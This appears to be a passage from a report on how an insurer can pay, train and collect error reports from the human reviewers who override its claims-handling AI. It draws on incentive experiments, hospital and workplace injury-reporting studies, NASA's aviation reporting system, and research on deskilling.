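| Pay | Ended at the best location | Choices outside the business district, first ten rounds | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round | about 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | about 40% | 51% | 96 francs |
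| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | over 80% | 82% | 111 francs |

People who earned a share of the profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more but took less care. They spent 24 seconds on each decision and 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 31 seconds and 82% in the group paid only for the last ten rounds.

Two more groups also earned half the profits from the last ten rounds, but their game would end halfway if they had made less than 800 francs by then. In the group that received no compensation for an early end, only 45% of those who played to the end finished at the best location, compared with 65% in the group that would receive 250 francs. In a comparison of everyone's location after ten rounds, the threat of an early end was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of the compensation could be due to chance.

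The delayed scheme might have worked partly as a hint that exploring was worthwhile. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing schemes and had each person roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the delayed scheme, 69% still ended at the best location. A replication in China and the United States, registered as Huang (2025), *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, was still under way in March 2026.

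The game was designed to reward exploration, so its results can't show how much a claims reviewer should explore. A bad batch of lemonade also harmed no one, whereas a customer may go unpaid while a reviewer learns.

### A reviewer's first month with a new AI

The insurer could apply these results by paying each reviewer a fixed $44 for the first four weeks, in place of the usual bonus and with no deductions, and asking them to spread their 80 checks over all types of claim. To protect customers, a second reviewer would examine every override before the insurer acts on it, and the first reviewer would get the answer within days. From the fifth week, reviewers would earn the normal bonus, plus a payment for any report from the first month that leads to a fix.

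The insurer should publish the whole plan before it starts and keep first-month mistakes out of appraisals. If managers can bring back the deductions after two bad weeks, reviewers will behave as though the deductions were still in place.

Since a fixed payment also tempts people to put in less effort, each reviewer should keep a short record of what they checked and found. The insurer shouldn't pay for wrong overrides, even though Manso's contract sometimes rewards failure, because anyone can produce wrong overrides by rejecting claims unread.

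### When rewards suppress information

Learning also depends on people reporting what went wrong. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units by reading charts, visiting wards and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors (correlation 0.74).

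Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes. A nurse in one punitive unit who had made a mistake said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. The correlation with leadership was strong for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) but weak for those that investigators also found in the charts (0.31).

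The study covered only eight units, so the true correlations could be much weaker or stronger. Edmondson also couldn't separate errors made from errors detected. The study gives good reason to distrust a low error count, but it doesn't prove that open units are safer.

Bonuses for injury-free periods might discourage workers from reporting injuries and hazards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, opens with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Many experts told GAO that such bonuses discourage reporting, but GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and neither found a relationship between the two.

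Other evidence on whether safety rewards discourage injury reporting is also mixed. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, the survey found that reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers, but found no relationship between reporting and safety rewards. By contrast, a workplace case study, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, concluded that safety incentives had an indirect but significant negative influence on reporting. Some workers in research reviewed by *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* said they would rather collect a bonus for having no lost-time injuries than report an injury.

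Comparing claims for minor and serious injuries may help detect missing reports. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study of farms that had a financial incentive through their insurance premiums. Injury claims fell, but claims for injuries that kept people off work for 30 days or more did not. Serious injuries are hard to hide, so part of the fall may have come from people not reporting minor ones.

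Managers can also falsify the count. SHRM, a human resources association, reports that a jury convicted a former safety manager at the contractor Stone & Webster of fraud for falsifying injury records at three nuclear plants to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses.

A target of "no AI errors found" would create the same temptations. Suppose two teams each receive 50 wrong recommendations, and one reports 35 while the other reports 10. The second team looks better on the target, although it let through 40 errors and the first let through 15. The insurer should instead estimate errors from second reviews, which don't depend on reviewers' willingness to report. It can also use the farm comparison. If reports of small AI errors fall while large losses and successful appeals hold steady, reviewers have probably stopped reporting.

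### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has long had a way to make reporting safer for the person who does it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident about six weeks earlier, but the warning stayed within United. In 1976, NASA and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

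Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think compromised safety, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish them. It removes names before storing a report and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

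FAA rules forbid the agency to use the other reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't reveal a lack of competence, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a strong personal reason to report it quickly.

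Aviation specialists at NASA read the reports and alert whoever can remove a serious hazard, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA can't order anyone to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, and a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report.

An insurer needs its own system for reporting AI errors because public systems serve other purposes. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and California's law on advanced AI requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Neither will cover a wrong insurance payment that a reviewer quietly stops. Reports should go to someone who neither appraises reviewers nor runs the AI, perhaps in the risk department. The insurer can let people report anonymously and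 still reward them by giving each reporter a numbered receipt to claim credit later.

### From an override to a correction

Most of what reviewers learn will come from ordinary overrides. The insurer can turn those into corrections in five steps:

1. **Record each override with its reason.** The reviewer picks a reason from the short list already used for stated doubts, and the system adds the type of claim and the version of the AI. This should take one click, so that overriding doesn't become more work than accepting. Longer explanations can stay limited to a random sample of all decisions.
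2. **Establish who was right.** A second review settles this. Some claims will have no clear answer, and the form should allow for that.
3. **Return the answer to the reviewer within two weeks.** It should include the evidence that settled the matter, and can go out with the reviewer's calibration results. Reviewers also need answers on a random sample of the recommendations they accepted, or they will never find out which errors they missed.
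4. **Pass patterns to the people who own the model.** Each week, an analyst counts the overrides by reason and type of claim. The owners must reply by a fixed date, either with a fix or with written reasons for not making one.
5. **Credit the people whose reports changed the system.** The insurer tells them what it changed, pays them and, if they agree, names them.

The second step also protects the AI from being trained on reviewers' mistakes, which would happen if the insurer retrained it on every override. In the used-car experiment, about two in three overrides were mistakes.

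In the review of injury underreporting, some workers said they saw no benefit from reporting or heard nothing afterwards, so replying to reports may matter as much as paying for them. Some of the Indonesian nurses interviewed for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* wanted more pay for reporting, but the study also cites an experiment suggesting that such pay has only a short-term effect.

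### Twelve overrides and a missing document

Over three weeks, the insurer's reviewers override the AI about 135 times. A missing document is normally the reason for about four of these overrides, but this time it accounts for 12. If nothing had changed, a count that high would occur only about once in 1,000 such periods. In all 12 cases, the AI had recommended refusing a water-damage claim because the customer hadn't sent a plumber's report.

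Second reviewers find that 11 of the 12 overrides were right. In those cases, the customer had sent the report as a photograph, and the software had been skipping image files since a recent update. In the twelfth, the report was missing, and the reviewer who made the override gets feedback but no penalty.

The model's owners then search for other water-damage refusals with a photograph attached and find 18 that reviewers had wrongly accepted. The insurer reopens those claims. At $2,000 each, the uncaught errors were costing about $12,000 a week. No single reviewer could have noticed the pattern, because each had handled only two or three of the cases.

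Before releasing a fix, the owners run it on the 29 claims the AI got wrong and on 200 it got right, to make sure it doesn't cause new errors. For four weeks after the release, second reviewers examine every water-damage refusal. At the old error rate they would find about 40 wrong refusals, so even a partial failure of the fix should be obvious.

Fixing the fault also ends the bonuses that reviewers earned by catching it. Eleven correct overrides in three weeks earned them $220, or about $3,800 a year. To make up for this, the insurer could divide $4,000 among the reviewers who made those overrides, and it would recover the money in less than three days.

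### Keeping reviewers' skills

People who mostly approve an AI's work may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

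The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised test of skill loss. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code, though they had chosen how to use it.

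Neither study looked at people who only accept or reject recommendations. Reviewers who approve files unread get even less practice than the doctors and developers did, which suggests that their skills could decline at least as much.

The insurer could give each reviewer a protected hour a week to decide roughly six closed claims without the AI and then see the right answers. This would cost about $600 a week for the team. The AI makes 47 wrong recommendations a week in the two groups of claims that get full review. If reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish doctors' detection rate, they would miss eight more errors a week, at a cost of $16,000. The practice hour would pay for itself if it prevented 4% of that loss.

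An hour a week is a guess, since neither study tested how much practice people need. The insurer should therefore track the team's unaided accuracy from the first month with the new AI. It should also exclude the practice hour from the quota, because managers with a backlog will otherwise cancel it first.
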